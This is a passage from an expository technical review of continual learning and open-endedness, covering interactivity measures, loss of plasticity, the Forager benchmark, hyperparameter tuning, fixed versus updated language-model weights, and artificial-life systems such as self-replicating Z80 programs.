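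Another remedy is to change the definition, so that only outputs count and both terms take the future inputs as known. If x stands for the inputs and y for the outputs, the measure becomes

K(future y | future x) − K(future y | future x, past behaviour).

An agent's description and its inputs together determine its outputs, so this quantity can't be much greater than C. The agent that copies its input now scores about zero, as does the one that always outputs zero. The replaying machine still scores about 1,000 bits, so the change fixes the upper limit but not the thesis.

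### A version that an agent can estimate

Because K is uncomputable, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with the agent's own prediction errors. Behaviour counts as complex for an agent if the agent predicts it badly. They give the agent a predictor v, called a value function, whose parameters θ can change. This function estimates the discounted sum of all future behaviour, both inputs and outputs, the way a reinforcement learning agent often estimates its future reward.

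The temporal-difference error compares two successive predictions:

δ(θ) = b_new + γ v(b_new; θ) − v(b_old; θ).

When the agent was at b_old, the predictor estimated everything still to come. One step later, part of it has arrived, so the earlier estimate should equal that part plus γ times the new estimate. The difference between the two is δ.

To estimate interactivity, the agent compares two copies of its predictor over a simulated future. One copy keeps the parameters θ₀ that it has at the start, and the other updates its parameters after every step. The estimate is

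Σ [δₖ²(θ₀) − δₖ²(θₖ₋₁)],

where δₖ is the error at step k and θₖ₋₁ are the parameters after k − 1 updates. The frozen copy's errors stand for the complexity of the future without the past, and the updated copy's errors stand for its complexity given the past. The estimate is high if the agent would predict badly without further learning but well with it.

The single-number learner is a simple case, with γ = 0 and the stored number p as its only parameter. When the observations switch from zeros to ones, p is almost exactly 0. Over the next 100 steps, the frozen copy is wrong by 1 every time, so its squared errors add up to 100. The other copy keeps moving halfway to each observation, and its squared errors add up to 4/3. The estimate of interactivity is the difference between these sums, about 98.7.

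This table compares the original measure with the estimate for this learner over 100 steps.

| Sequence to predict | Interactivity by program length (bits) | Estimate from squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 | About 0 |
| Random bits | About 0 | About 0 on average |
| A random 1,000-bit block, repeated | About 100 | About 0 on average |
| 100 ones after a switch from zeros | About 0 | 98.7 |

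The two measures disagree on the last two sequences, partly because the predictor is too weak to recognise the block. But a predictor that had already learned the block perfectly would also give an estimate of zero, because its frozen copy would make no errors. The original definition compares a reader who knows nothing of the past with one who knows all of it. In the estimate, even the frozen copy has learned from the past, so the comparison measures only how much further learning would help. This makes the estimate a better measure of adaptation than the quantity it is supposed to approximate, at least for the replaying machine.

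### How the agent learns to seek interactivity

The agent has to choose its actions before it knows the errors they will lead to. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore assume that it has a differentiable model of its environment, meaning a simulator that can be used to work out how a small change in any action would change what follows. At each step the agent does the following:

1. It simulates the next T steps with its current policy.
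2. It runs the frozen and updated copies of its predictor on the simulated steps and computes the estimate of interactivity.
3. It adjusts the parameters of its policy in the direction that would raise the estimate.
4. It takes a real action, then updates its real predictor with the result.

The third step requires a meta-gradient, which is a gradient that takes account of how an action changes later learning. For example, suppose that the single-number learner has p = 0 and that the agent can choose two actions, a₁ and a₂, each between −1 and 1. After the first action, the updated copy has p = a₁/2. Both copies make the same error on the first action, so the estimate depends on the second:

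a₂² − (a₂ − a₁/2)² = a₁a₂ − a₁²/4.

If the agent treated the updated value of p as fixed, it would have no reason to prefer one first action over another. The meta-gradient shows that a₁ also matters, because the predictor's update on a₁ changes its prediction of a₂. The best choices are to play 1 twice or −1 twice, which both give 0.75. Playing 1 and then −1 gives −1.25, because the first action moves the prediction away from the second.

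Once p has reached 1, continuing to play 1 gives an estimate of zero, but playing −1 twice gives 3. An agent that seeks interactivity therefore creates its own non-stationarity by moving away from its predictor's current predictions, consistently enough for the predictor to learn the new behavior.

The method requires a model that few agents have. Lewandowski and colleagues note that an agent in an external environment would have to learn one or train a value function to estimate interactivity directly.

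### Other rewards for curiosity

Interactivity closely resembles some of the rewards that researchers use to make agents explore. One of these is predictive information, which William Bialek and colleagues introduced in 2001 and which is the Shannon mutual information between past and future. If 1,000 coin flips decide the repeated block, predictive information is 1,000 bits, the same as interactivity, so it has the same problem with recordings. More generally, Grünwald and Vitányi state in a 2008 chapter that the average algorithmic information between two strings is close to their Shannon information if the probabilities have a short description.

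The estimate from prediction errors is closer to learning progress, a reward that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) compares learning progress with surprisal, which rewards an agent for observations that its model considered improbable. An agent that seeks surprisal will keep watching a television that shows only noise. Learning progress instead rewards the agent for how much its model's prediction of an observation improves after learning from it. Elmoznino and colleagues write that noise gets no reward because it doesn't improve the model, but this depends on the learner. If the single-number learner watches coin flips, each update moves p towards the latest flip. This reduces the average squared error on that flip from 1/3 to 1/12, which counts as learning progress even though p is no better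 at predicting the next flip.

Interactivity avoids this because it tests each update on later steps. Csaky does something similar with a reward that compares how the parameters from before and after an update perform on the observations that follow. Csaky uses recorded experience for this comparison, while Lewandowski and colleagues use a simulated future.

Testing on later observations has its own drawback. Elmoznino and colleagues show that, on average, a reward of this kind includes both what the agent learns about the environment's rules and what the present observation reveals about the next one when the rules are already known. For example, a robot that sees which corridor it is in can predict its next view better without learning anything new about the building. The single-number learner's 98.7 is similar, because at each switch the learner finds out again which half of an unchanging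 cycle it is in.

### Is the need to keep learning built in?

According to Theorem 2, an agent that seeks to maximise estimated interactivity is limited by its finite capacity and, if it stops learning, does worse than it could. These were also the two requirements that Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues set for a big world simulator.

The proof of the first claim uses algorithmic complexity, but the theorem concerns squared prediction errors, which have different units and can behave differently. In the example with two actions, doubling both actions multiplies the estimate by four without changing capacity. The outputs therefore need a size limit, and Lewandowski and colleagues do normalise them in their experiment. The proof also repeats the step from Theorem 1 that fails when the environment supplies complex inputs.

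The proof of the second claim has separate parts for the predictor and the policy. The objective is defined as the benefit of further updates. If the predictor stops changing, the frozen and updated copies are identical, so the estimate of that benefit is exactly zero.

If the policy stops changing, its actions become predictable. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the predictor could then converge on them, which would lower interactivity. But whether this happens depends on the predictor's capacity. Suppose an unchanging policy uses a counter to play 100 ones and then 100 zeros, repeatedly. The single-number learner never settles on this sequence, and estimated interactivity returns to 98.7 at every switch. So interactivity can remain high even if the policy's parameters stay fixed. With a predictor that could count to 200, the estimate would fall to zero once it had learned the cycle,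 and the policy would have to change to raise it again.

It is reasonable to build the need to learn into the objective, because a test of continual learning should give a low score to a system that stops learning. In most existing tests, a researcher has to design the changes by hand. In a test based on interactivity, the agent produces the changes itself, so the test needs no outside data and becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable.

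But the theorem then does little to show whether embedded agents in general should keep learning. Its second claim barely depends on the agent being embedded, because the estimate would also fall to zero for an agent outside its environment, like Alexei with his video game, if that agent's predictor stopped changing. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents with other goals, such as the delivery robot, which gains nothing by surprising its own predictor.

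Lewandowski and colleagues suggest adding interactivity to an ordinary reward to encourage exploration. This could help a delivery robot that doesn't yet know its building. In a building that never changed, though, a robot that had found the best routes might keep leaving them to collect the extra reward, and so deliver fewer parcels.

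## Experiments on whether learning systems keep adapting

Lewandowski and colleagues tested interactivity on an agent that has no outside world. Interactivity is an estimate of how much further learning would improve an agent's predictions of its own behaviour. Their agent produces an action of 1,000 numbers at each step and observes only its own previous action. Other experiments give the learner a world to explore and change that world's rules as it learns.

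### An agent that observes only its own actions

The agent has a policy network that turns its last action into the next one, and a linear predictor that predicts its future actions by multiplying the last action by a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of adjustable weights. It learns by the method described earlier, simulating ten future actions at each step.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy, each with up to four layers of weights. In a deep linear policy, every layer multiplies its input by a matrix. A deep ReLU policy also has rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero between layers. ReLUs let a network represent many more functions, but the linear policy sustained its interactivity while the ReLU policy's interactivity collapsed.

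The linear policy's actions looked like a wave whose shape kept changing. A simple example shows why estimated interactivity is high in this case. Suppose the action is two numbers that give a point on a circle, and the policy rotates the point by 10 degrees at each step. Each number then rises and falls in a regular wave, which a fixed matrix can predict forever. Once the predictor has learned that matrix, further learning brings no benefit and estimated interactivity is zero. If the policy then drifts towards turns of 15 degrees, the matrix becomes wrong and the predictor has something to learn again. The ReLU policy's actions had no predictable structure, so learning could not help the predictor.

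Widening the linear policy raised its interactivity slightly, while deepening it raised interactivity a lot but also made interactivity oscillate more. Multiplying by four matrices in a row has the same effect as multiplying by one suitable matrix, so a deeper linear policy can represent the same functions as a shallow one, unless its inner layers are too narrow. But depth changes how fast learning can alter the function. If a policy multiplies its input by one weight of 1, raising that weight by 0.1 changes the output by 10%. If it multiplies by four such weights, raising each by 0.1 changes the output by 46%, since 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46. Lewandowski and colleagues also attribute the gain to quicker changes in the function. "Capacity" in this experiment therefore means mainly speed of adaptation, whereas their Theorem 1 is about how much behaviour an automaton of a given size can generate. The result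 fits the theorem's general point that more resources allow more interactivity, but doesn't test it.

The paper and its appendix do not state how many random seeds or time steps the experiment used. The graphs have error bands, but the researchers ran no significance test. They also suggest a technical reason for the ReLU policy's failure. The method improves the policy by tracing each weight's effect through ten simulated steps of up to four layers each, which is like training a network up to 40 layers deep. These calculations can become unstable, which could explain part of the gap. The ReLU policy may therefore have collapsed more because of this training method than because of a limited ability to adapt.

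### What a test without an outside world can show

The test runs in less than a day on one modern graphics processor. It is a reasonable way to check whether a learning algorithm can keep learning for a long time without breaking down.

The experiment is much less informative about embedded agents. The agent runs on an ordinary computer that the task cannot affect. Its calculations take no time in any world, nothing can damage its memory, and its actions leave no marks for it to find later. The agent also chooses every change it meets, whereas a delivery robot has to cope with locked doors and worn wheels whether or not they suit its predictor. An agent that is good at setting itself learnable problems may be poor at solving problems it did not choose. Testing that ability requires an environment that changes independently of the agent's choices.

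### How neural networks lose plasticity

Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that an interactivity-seeking agent can appear to lose plasticity because it continually changes its own experience. In deep learning, loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task ruins performance on old ones. The standard reference is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, which Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained ordinary networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks gradually came to learn no better than shallow ones. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few little-used units to random values.

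One suspected cause of networks losing their ability to adapt is that some units get stuck at zero. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs 2x − 5 when that number is positive and zero otherwise, and its input x always lies between 0 and 1. Then 2x − 5 is always negative, so the unit always outputs zero. A small change to the 2 or the 5 doesn't affect the output, so training leaves both numbers unchanged and the unit keeps outputting zero. A network that loses units in this way has fewer left for the next task. Linear networks don't have this problem because their units don't replace negative values with zero.

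Dead units are not the whole story. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Forager*, call the precise cause elusive and list several other suspects from earlier work:

- The random weights a network starts with have properties that help it learn, and training wears these away.
- The numbers the network has to predict change in size.
- Researchers choose poor settings for the learning algorithm.

A 2025 study found that learning systems lose less of their ability to adapt when they collect experience from many copies of an environment in parallel. Researchers who train this way may never notice the problem. A single robot can't use this remedy because it has only one stream of experience.

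Others doubt that loss of plasticity is a general problem. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points to common techniques that substantially reduce it, such as layer normalisation, which keeps signals inside a network at a standard scale, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. It also mentions researchers who think the loss is an artefact of switching abruptly between tasks and may not occur when an environment changes gradually.

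### A world that fits in a tenth of a gigabyte

Many reinforcement learning benchmarks are smaller than the agents trained on them. An Atari game console has 128 bytes of working memory and each game's program takes about 4 kilobytes, while DQN, a small agent by current standards, has about 1.7 million weights. Jelly Bean World, an earlier test of never-ending learning, has an infinite grid that is larger than any agent, but the computer has to store every part the agent has visited, so the program needs more memory as the agent explores.

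Tang and colleagues designed Forager to avoid this problem. The agent walks around a grid collecting mushrooms, some valuable and some poisonous, and sees only a small square around itself. The grid wraps around at the edges, so the agent can walk in one direction forever without the program storing anything new. The table gives averages from five runs of ten million steps on a similar large foraging task.

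| Program | Steps per second | Memory (GB) | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forager | 159,879 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Foragax, a version for graphics processors | 2,678 | 0.6 | 1.04 |
| Jelly Bean World | 487 | 13.2 | 5.70 |

Foragax is slower for a single agent, but it can run hundreds of trials at once.

Forager's world has to be finite to keep its memory use constant. The largest grid in the paper has a million cells, and an agent with enough memory could record them all. Tang and colleagues accept that some agents could stop learning in versions of Forager whose rules never change, but they expect the limited agents that researchers use to still need to keep adapting.

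A first experiment varied only how much of the grid DQN could see. Morels worth 30 points each grew on one side and were slow to return after picking. Oyster mushrooms worth 1 point and death caps worth −1 grew on the other side and returned quickly. With the widest views, DQN behaved almost exactly like a search program that knew where everything was. It gathered oyster mushrooms and crossed over whenever the morels had grown back. DQN had no memory that could lead it to check on morels it couldn't see. With a view seven cells wide it rarely visited them, and with views of three or five cells it wandered with little purpose.

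### Better memory helped more than the remedies

In the main experiment, purple and orange mushrooms grow in two regions, and their values switch every 250,000 steps without warning. The agent's view is nine cells wide.

| Mushroom | Value before the switch | Value after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Purple, top region | +4 | −14 |
| Orange, top region | −2 | −8 |
| Purple, bottom region | −8 | −2 |
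| Orange, bottom region | −14 | +4 |

Every row averages −5, so a fixed rule that depends only on a mushroom's place and colour loses 5 points per mushroom eaten in the long run. The best such rule is to eat nothing. To do better, an agent must either change its rule or remember something about its recent rewards.

Tang and colleagues compared two standard agents over ten million steps, with 30 runs for each. DQN estimates the value of each action and learns from stored experience, while PPO adjusts its policy directly and limits the size of each change. DQN's performance declined slightly over time and PPO's declined dramatically. Both did even worse when the researchers froze their weights halfway through, so they had been adapting, though poorly. The frozen agents could forage well only under the values that applied when they were frozen.

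The researchers then added remedies for loss of plasticity and, separately, two kinds of memory. One is an average of recent rewards, with each reward's weight set to halve in about seven steps. The other is a recurrent network, which learns what to carry over from one step to the next.

| Addition | Effect on DQN | Effect on PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pull weights towards their starting values | Clear gain | Ended the loss of plasticity |
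| Pull weights towards zero | No clear gain | Largely prevented the loss |
| Shrink weights and add noise at intervals | No clear gain | Largely prevented the loss |
| Reset inactive units | Clear gain | – |
| Use units that respond to both positive and negative signals | Clear gain | – |
| Add a second, slowly changing network | No clear gain | – |
| Average of recent rewards | Equal to the best remedy | Clear gain, with a slower loss |
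| Recurrent network | Some gain, but less than the average of rewards | Best agent of all, with no loss |

None of the remedies brought either agent close to the search program, which has access to the whole grid and every mushroom's value, but the recurrent version of PPO came very close. Tang and colleagues conclude that building a better agent state helped most. This is the paper's most important result, since much of the field has concentrated on keeping weights trainable. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the recurrent layer outputs 1,024 numbers and the layer it replaces outputs 512. The extra size is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since adding one number, the average of recent rewards, also helped both agents.

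Freezing the recurrent agent halfway still caused a large drop in performance, so it was also relearning after each switch. But frozen agents that used recurrent PPO or an average of rewards did better than all the other frozen agents, because their memory let them make some of the adjustments that the others made by changing their weights.

An agent with memory could in principle handle the switching task in Forager with a fixed rule. It would eat purple mushrooms in the top region until eating one loses 14 points, then eat orange ones in the bottom region until the same thing happens, then go back. Apart from what the agent needs to find its way, this rule takes one bit of memory. It loses 14 points at each of the 39 switches, or 546 points in ten million steps. Tang and colleagues write that the agent must track in versions of Forager with changing rules, but given the one-bit rule, this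 seems too strong for the switching task. Their description of that task limits the need for endless policy change to non-recurrent agents, and they note that a recurrent agent could in principle learn to anticipate the switches. The experiment therefore shows how current learning algorithms behave, but it doesn't show that the task requires endless learning.

A harder version has four regions, each with its own species, and the species' values fluctuate over time. Every 100 steps, a signal marks the most rewarding region for ten steps. When the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and another with a new colour and new values replaces it. The agent's own success changes what it has to learn, which makes this version closer to an embedded agent's situation than the fixed timetable of switches. All the versions of PPO stopped improving early and stayed well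 below the search programs, which don't learn but have access to the current values that the learners have to find out. Combining a recurrent network with the average of rewards gave only a modest advantage.

### Choosing settings with knowledge of the future

Learning algorithms have hyperparameters, which are settings the designer chooses, such as how far to move the weights at each update. DQN has more than 14 of them. Researchers usually try many combinations, run each for the agent's whole simulated life, and report the best. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) object that this defeats the purpose of testing continual learning, because a designer who has seen the whole life can pick settings that suit changes the agent is supposed to meet unprepared. Designers can't tune a robot this way before it starts work. The researchers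 argue against the practice again in a 2025 position paper, *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*.

A learner that stores a single number and moves it halfway to each observation does very well on long runs of ones and zeros, but on coin flips it does worse than if it never moved the number. If coin flips replace the runs early on, a designer who has seen only the start of the sequence will choose large steps, while one who has seen all of it will choose tiny ones.

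Mesbahi and colleagues propose tuning an agent's settings on only the first k percent of its life and then leaving them fixed. In one of their tests, DQN moves a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries of its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. The agent lives for ten million steps, so tuning with k = 1 uses the first 100,000, which include ten swaps. DQN's performance collapsed after the tuning period. It also collapsed in a pole-balancing task whose rules never change, so unforeseen changes were not the only cause. Short tuning tends to favor fast learning, which can become unstable later. In the catching task, tuning on 1% of the agent's life gave a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the rate from tuning on its whole life.

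Several remedies for loss of plasticity did well in this stricter test, including layer normalisation and the second, slowly changing network. However, that network did not clearly improve DQN's performance in Forager, so a remedy that works in one test may not work in another.

The objection is strong against claims that an algorithm can handle changes its designer did not foresee, but weaker when the aim is to find out what an algorithm can do at its best. Tuning on part of a life also requires an arbitrary choice of k, which Mesbahi and colleagues say depends on the experimenter's goals. In the switching task, Tang and colleagues tuned their agents on the first 10% of the ten million steps. This covered four periods of 250,000 steps, so the agents were tuned on each set of mushroom values twice. Their comparison is fairer than one with lifetime tuning, but the rest of the task contained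 no changes that the tuning had not already covered.

### Written notes or new weights

The same question arises for large language models, the networks behind chatbots and many software agents. In ordinary use, such a model's weights do not change after training. It adapts through its context, the text it can use when producing the next word. An agent built on such a model can also write notes during one task and read them at the start of another. Researchers disagree about whether this is enough for continual adaptation or whether the weights must also keep changing.

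In theory, a fixed network with notes is not very restricted, because the robot with chalk showed that a fixed controller can carry out any computation if it can write unlimited marks and find them again. Notes also have practical advantages. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes frequent weight updates as expensive and technically difficult, especially if each user needs a different version of the model. Most chat services already keep some form of written memory about their users.

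The case for changing the weights begins with the same essay's argument that a model can't fit an unlimited number of notes or retrieved documents into its context. Models often learn a new task well from examples in the context, but there is no universal recipe for carrying what they learned beyond it. The essay also finds that models do not necessarily learn a whole new field as efficiently as one might hope, given how many related tasks they have trained on. The 2026 NeurIPS workshop *Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models and Embodied Agents* likewise describes training a system once as increasingly insufficient, though this is a statement of the workshop's purpose rather than evidence.

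Changing the weights could bring back forgetting and loss of plasticity. The essay argues that size and broad initial training have greatly reduced both. Developers train language models in several stages on very different data, which could not work if each stage destroyed the results of the previous one. Larger models also forget less, and broad initial training helps them more than it helps small ones. This is good evidence that large networks can tolerate a few planned changes of training data. It is weaker evidence about an agent that updates itself throughout years of use, because developers choose the data for each stage and can smooth the transitions between stages.

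Forager's freezing test separates the two kinds of adaptation unusually clearly, but it doesn't settle the matter for either side. The best agent used both kinds and got worse when its weights stopped changing. However, its training never required one set of weights to work both before and after a switch, so it could rely on further updates. An agent trained to work with fixed weights might have found the one-bit rule. The networks were also tiny compared with language models.

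How well a system with fixed weights can adapt depends largely on what changes. If a delivery robot has trained with wheels in every state of wear, it can estimate the current wear, store that as a number and adjust its driving. If the building installs turnstiles, a note reading "push the bar" helps only if the robot's network can already turn those words into the right movement. Notes work well for facts that a system knows how to use, but less well for skills it lacks, unless it can build them from skills it has.

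Some methods combine notes in context with weight updates. In context distillation, a model trains to give the same answers without a note as it gives with it, and another note can then take its place. According to the essay, writing notes, retrieving them and distilling them into the weights may be enough once this takes little compute. Alternatively, the sharp division between context and weights may itself be the obstacle, since animals' learning systems overlap across timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. The essay adds that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal. A language model could find new results in an area of mathematics even if a mathematician would learn that area more efficiently.

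## Computational environments that keep producing novelty

In Forager, a researcher decides in advance what will change. Researchers have also tried to build environments that keep producing new things without such a plan. An agent in one of these might have to adapt for as long as it exists.

### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness by an observer's prediction errors. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, strategies for a game or states of a grid. The observer learns a model from the artifacts it has seen. ℓ(t, T) is the model's error in predicting artifact T after the observer has seen the first t artifacts, and E is the average over any randomness.

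The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

It is learnable if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Novelty means that an observer who stopped learning would keep meeting artifacts harder to predict than all earlier ones. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always helps the observer predict later ones.

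A television that shows only noise is not open-ended, because once the observer has learned the noise's distribution, its error stops rising. If the television keeps being switched to arbitrary new kinds of noise, the observer may keep seeing something new, but it can't use the earlier kinds to predict the next one, so the system isn't learnable.

Some very simple systems meet both conditions. Suppose a number starts at 0 and rises or falls by 1 at each step, depending on a coin flip. The best prediction of any later value is the latest value seen, and the mean squared error of predicting step T from step t is T − t. After 10 steps, the error is 90 for the 100th value and 190 for the 200th, so the sequence is novel. After 50 steps, the error for the 100th value falls to 50, so the sequence is also learnable. The process is therefore open-ended by the definition, though not inventive in the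 ordinary sense.

In this example, an observer that stops updating does worse and worse, while one that always stores the latest value has an error of 1 at every step. The observer must therefore keep updating, but it only has to replace one number using a fixed rule, which Bowling and Elelimy would call remembering. The definition also does not cover agents that don't need to predict the artifacts, such as a delivery robot that could ignore a lobby screen displaying the number.

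### The observer's capacity

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. The designs may be new to a mouse, but it can't learn from them. An engineering student finds them both new and learnable. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them but finds nothing new.

Memory also matters. Suppose a person reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty. At first each article helps with later ones, but eventually the reader starts to forget. Someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, however many other articles they have read. Learnability then fails because the reader has too little memory. A reader who could remember all of Wikipedia would instead run out of new articles, so novelty would fail.

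Hughes and colleagues therefore count a system as open-ended up to a time limit. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its abilities kept surprising human observers for about a month of training, and then the novelty began to level off.

### Why universality is not enough

The Game of Life can run any program, but only from the right starting pattern. Most small patterns soon settle down, after which an observer can learn them completely.

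A program can run forever without repeating itself and still not be open-ended, because an observer's error in predicting its output may not keep rising. Suppose a pattern in Life computes the digits of π. An observer can predict every digit without error if it knows the program. If it treats the digits as random, it gives each one a probability of one tenth, so its error is the same every time.

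Universality also doesn't remove the limit on algorithmic information that applied to interactivity in a deterministic grid. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by the company GaiaLogic, claims a related limit for any architecture with a fixed mechanism and initial condition. It argues that joining finitely many such agents doesn't remove the limit, and that further growth requires a lasting external memory. In a deterministic world, though, that memory would be part of the world and subject to the same limit. The limit still allows open-endedness for a real observer, because a short program can take so long to run that no observer can work out its results in advance.

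### Outlasting an isolated system

In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) define open-endedness without relying on an observer. They start from the time by which a closed, finite, deterministic system must start repeating itself. For a row of w cells, each 0 or 1, this is 2ʷ steps, which they call the Poincaré recurrence time, t_P.

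They then divide a larger system into two parts, an "organism" and its "environment". The organism shows unbounded evolution if

t_r > t_P or t_r′ > t_P,

where t_r is the time its states take to start repeating, t_r′ is the same for its rules, and t_P is the limit for an isolated system of the organism's size. It shows innovation if no isolated system with a fixed rule could produce its sequence of states. Open-ended evolution requires both. The innovation condition should exclude cases such as a short stretch of a longer row, which may avoid repetition only because neighbouring cells keep feeding it new values.

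In the experiments, the organism was a ring of three to seven cells, with rules of the same kind as Rule 110. Each rule is a table of eight bits, one for each possible triplet of values, so there are 256 rules. The researchers compared three ways of changing the organism's rule at every step:

- **State-dependent.** The environment is another ring with a fixed rule. If a triplet in the organism is at least as frequent there as in the environment, the organism's entry for that triplet flips. In one example only the triplet 101 qualified, which turned Rule 30 (00011110) into Rule 62 (00111110).
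- **Environment-driven.** The environment is a ring of eight cells, and their values become the organism's new rule.
- **Random.** Each of the eight entries flips with probability one half.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that met both conditions.

| Organism's cells | State-dependent, environment of equal size | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as large | Environment-driven | Random |
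|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.0005 |

Adams and colleagues conclude that state-dependent rules work best, because their success doesn't fall as the organism grows and it rises with the size of the environment. The evidence for this is mixed. With an environment of equal size, state-dependent rules beat environment-driven ones only at seven cells. The two can be compared exactly for a four-cell organism with an eight-cell environment, where state-dependent rules succeeded in 2.94% of runs and environment-driven rules in 11.54%. The environment-driven version declines partly because its design limits the environment to 256 configurations, so the sequence of rules can't have a longer period than that, however large the organism becomes.

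"Unbounded" is a strong word for these results. An isolated seven-cell ring must repeat within 128 steps, so a run counts as unbounded if it goes longer than that without repeating. But when the environment also has seven cells, the whole system has 128 × 256 × 128 configurations (organism, rule and environment), so it must repeat within about 4.2 million steps. The limit of 128 also leaves out the organism's rule table. If the table counted as part of the organism's state, an isolated organism would have 32,768 configurations, and many fewer runs might qualify.

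These environments don't make adaptation necessary. The organism has no task and can't die, so it loses nothing if it starts to repeat. Its rule changes in response to its surroundings, but nothing favours rules that work better.

The criterion is also hard to apply to a real agent. In *PEPA*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use it to describe a four-legged robot that sets its own goals in an office building. They argue that the robot would meet the criterion if it generated an endless series of different goals and never repeated its behaviour. But an isolated machine with 100 bits of memory and a billion steps per second could take 40 trillion years to repeat, so nobody could observe the robot going longer without repeating. Adams and colleagues suggest using innovation as a substitute in such cases, but more than 99% of their environment-driven and random runs were innovative, so innovation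 barely distinguishes one run from another.

### Agents that arise inside the computation

In the constructions described so far, researchers choose which part of the computation is the agent. Others start without an agent and watch for one to form.

Early work on digital evolution usually began with a program that could already copy itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) gives the example of Tierra, for which Thomas Ray wrote such a program by hand. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and some became parasites. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead started with random programs that couldn't copy themselves. As the programs interacted, they could rewrite themselves and one another. Self-replicating programs tended to arise, with or without random mutations, even though the researchers had set no goal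 and rewarded nothing. The dynamics then kept becoming more complex.

Once self-copying programs are common, other programs are likely to be overwritten, so a kind of selection begins without a designer. This selection acts on lineages of programs, and a single program need not learn anything during its lifetime. A lineage would have to keep changing only if its competitors also kept changing.

The rules for running the programs also stay fixed. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the "norms" of Nils Barricelli, a pioneer of artificial life, which define the rules of interaction themselves. López-Díaz and Gershenson cite John von Neumann's related result that open-ended construction needs a description and separate machinery to interpret it. In the 2024 experiments, the programs could rewrite the descriptions but not the interpreter.

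Agents can also form in continuous cellular automata. Lenia is a version of the Game of Life in which each cell holds any value between 0 and 1. It can produce a great variety of patterns, but they are hard to find by hand. *Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Diverse Patterns in Self-Organizing Systems* (2019) automates the search, using Lenia as a test case. *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024) searches for update rules under which stable patterns form and respond to their surroundings. It systematically disturbs the patterns to guide the search and test the results.

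Here, adaptation happens during the search for a suitable rule, which stays fixed once found. A pattern that withstands a disturbance is like a glider that survives an encounter. Such an environment allows a lasting, responsive agent but doesn't require it to keep changing.

### Programs that pay for every instruction

In most of these systems, programs either compute without using up any resource or get computing time from an outside scheduler. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) gives programs an energy budget that computation uses up and other programs can drain. This makes the experiment more like a robot whose computer and wheels run on the same battery.

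The population consists of 16,384 programs, each of which starts as 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, an old processor. In each round:

1. Every program receives 24 units of energy, up to a limit of 255.
2. The programs form pairs, either at random or with neighbours on a grid, and each pair joins into a loop of 64 bytes.
3. Each program has its own processor, which can read and write anywhere on the loop. Every instruction uses one unit of energy, and a program with two thirds of the pair's energy has a two-thirds chance of running the next instruction.
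4. The loop splits back into two programs.

Programs have no command for reproduction, so to copy itself, a program must overwrite its partner, which takes at least 11 bytes of code. The STEAL instruction removes energy from the partner, but the program running it receives only 80% of that energy and the rest disappears. If copying uses 11 units and STEAL takes 16, a program's energy changes as follows in one encounter.

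| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

A program gains by stealing whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal end up with less than two that don't. Jha and colleagues call the non-stealing programs cooperative, but acknowledge that this is cooperation in a narrow sense, because these programs still reproduce by erasing their partners.

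Self-copying programs emerged from the random bytes, and stealing stayed rare even when partners met at random and couldn't remember each other. In one encounter, a non-stealing program overwrote its partner's STEAL instruction. When the partner's processor returned to that location, it jumped to an instruction that halted it, and the non-stealing program began copying itself over the partner's code.

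Jha and colleagues attribute the rarity of stealing partly to starvation. A pair receives 48 units of energy per round. If a thief steals d units with each copying operation, each operation uses 1 + 0.2d units. When d exceeds about 16.8, 11 operations need more than 48 units, so the thief runs out of energy before it finishes copying itself. Consistent with this calculation, thieves did much worse in a test without mutations when STEAL took 32 units than when it took 16.

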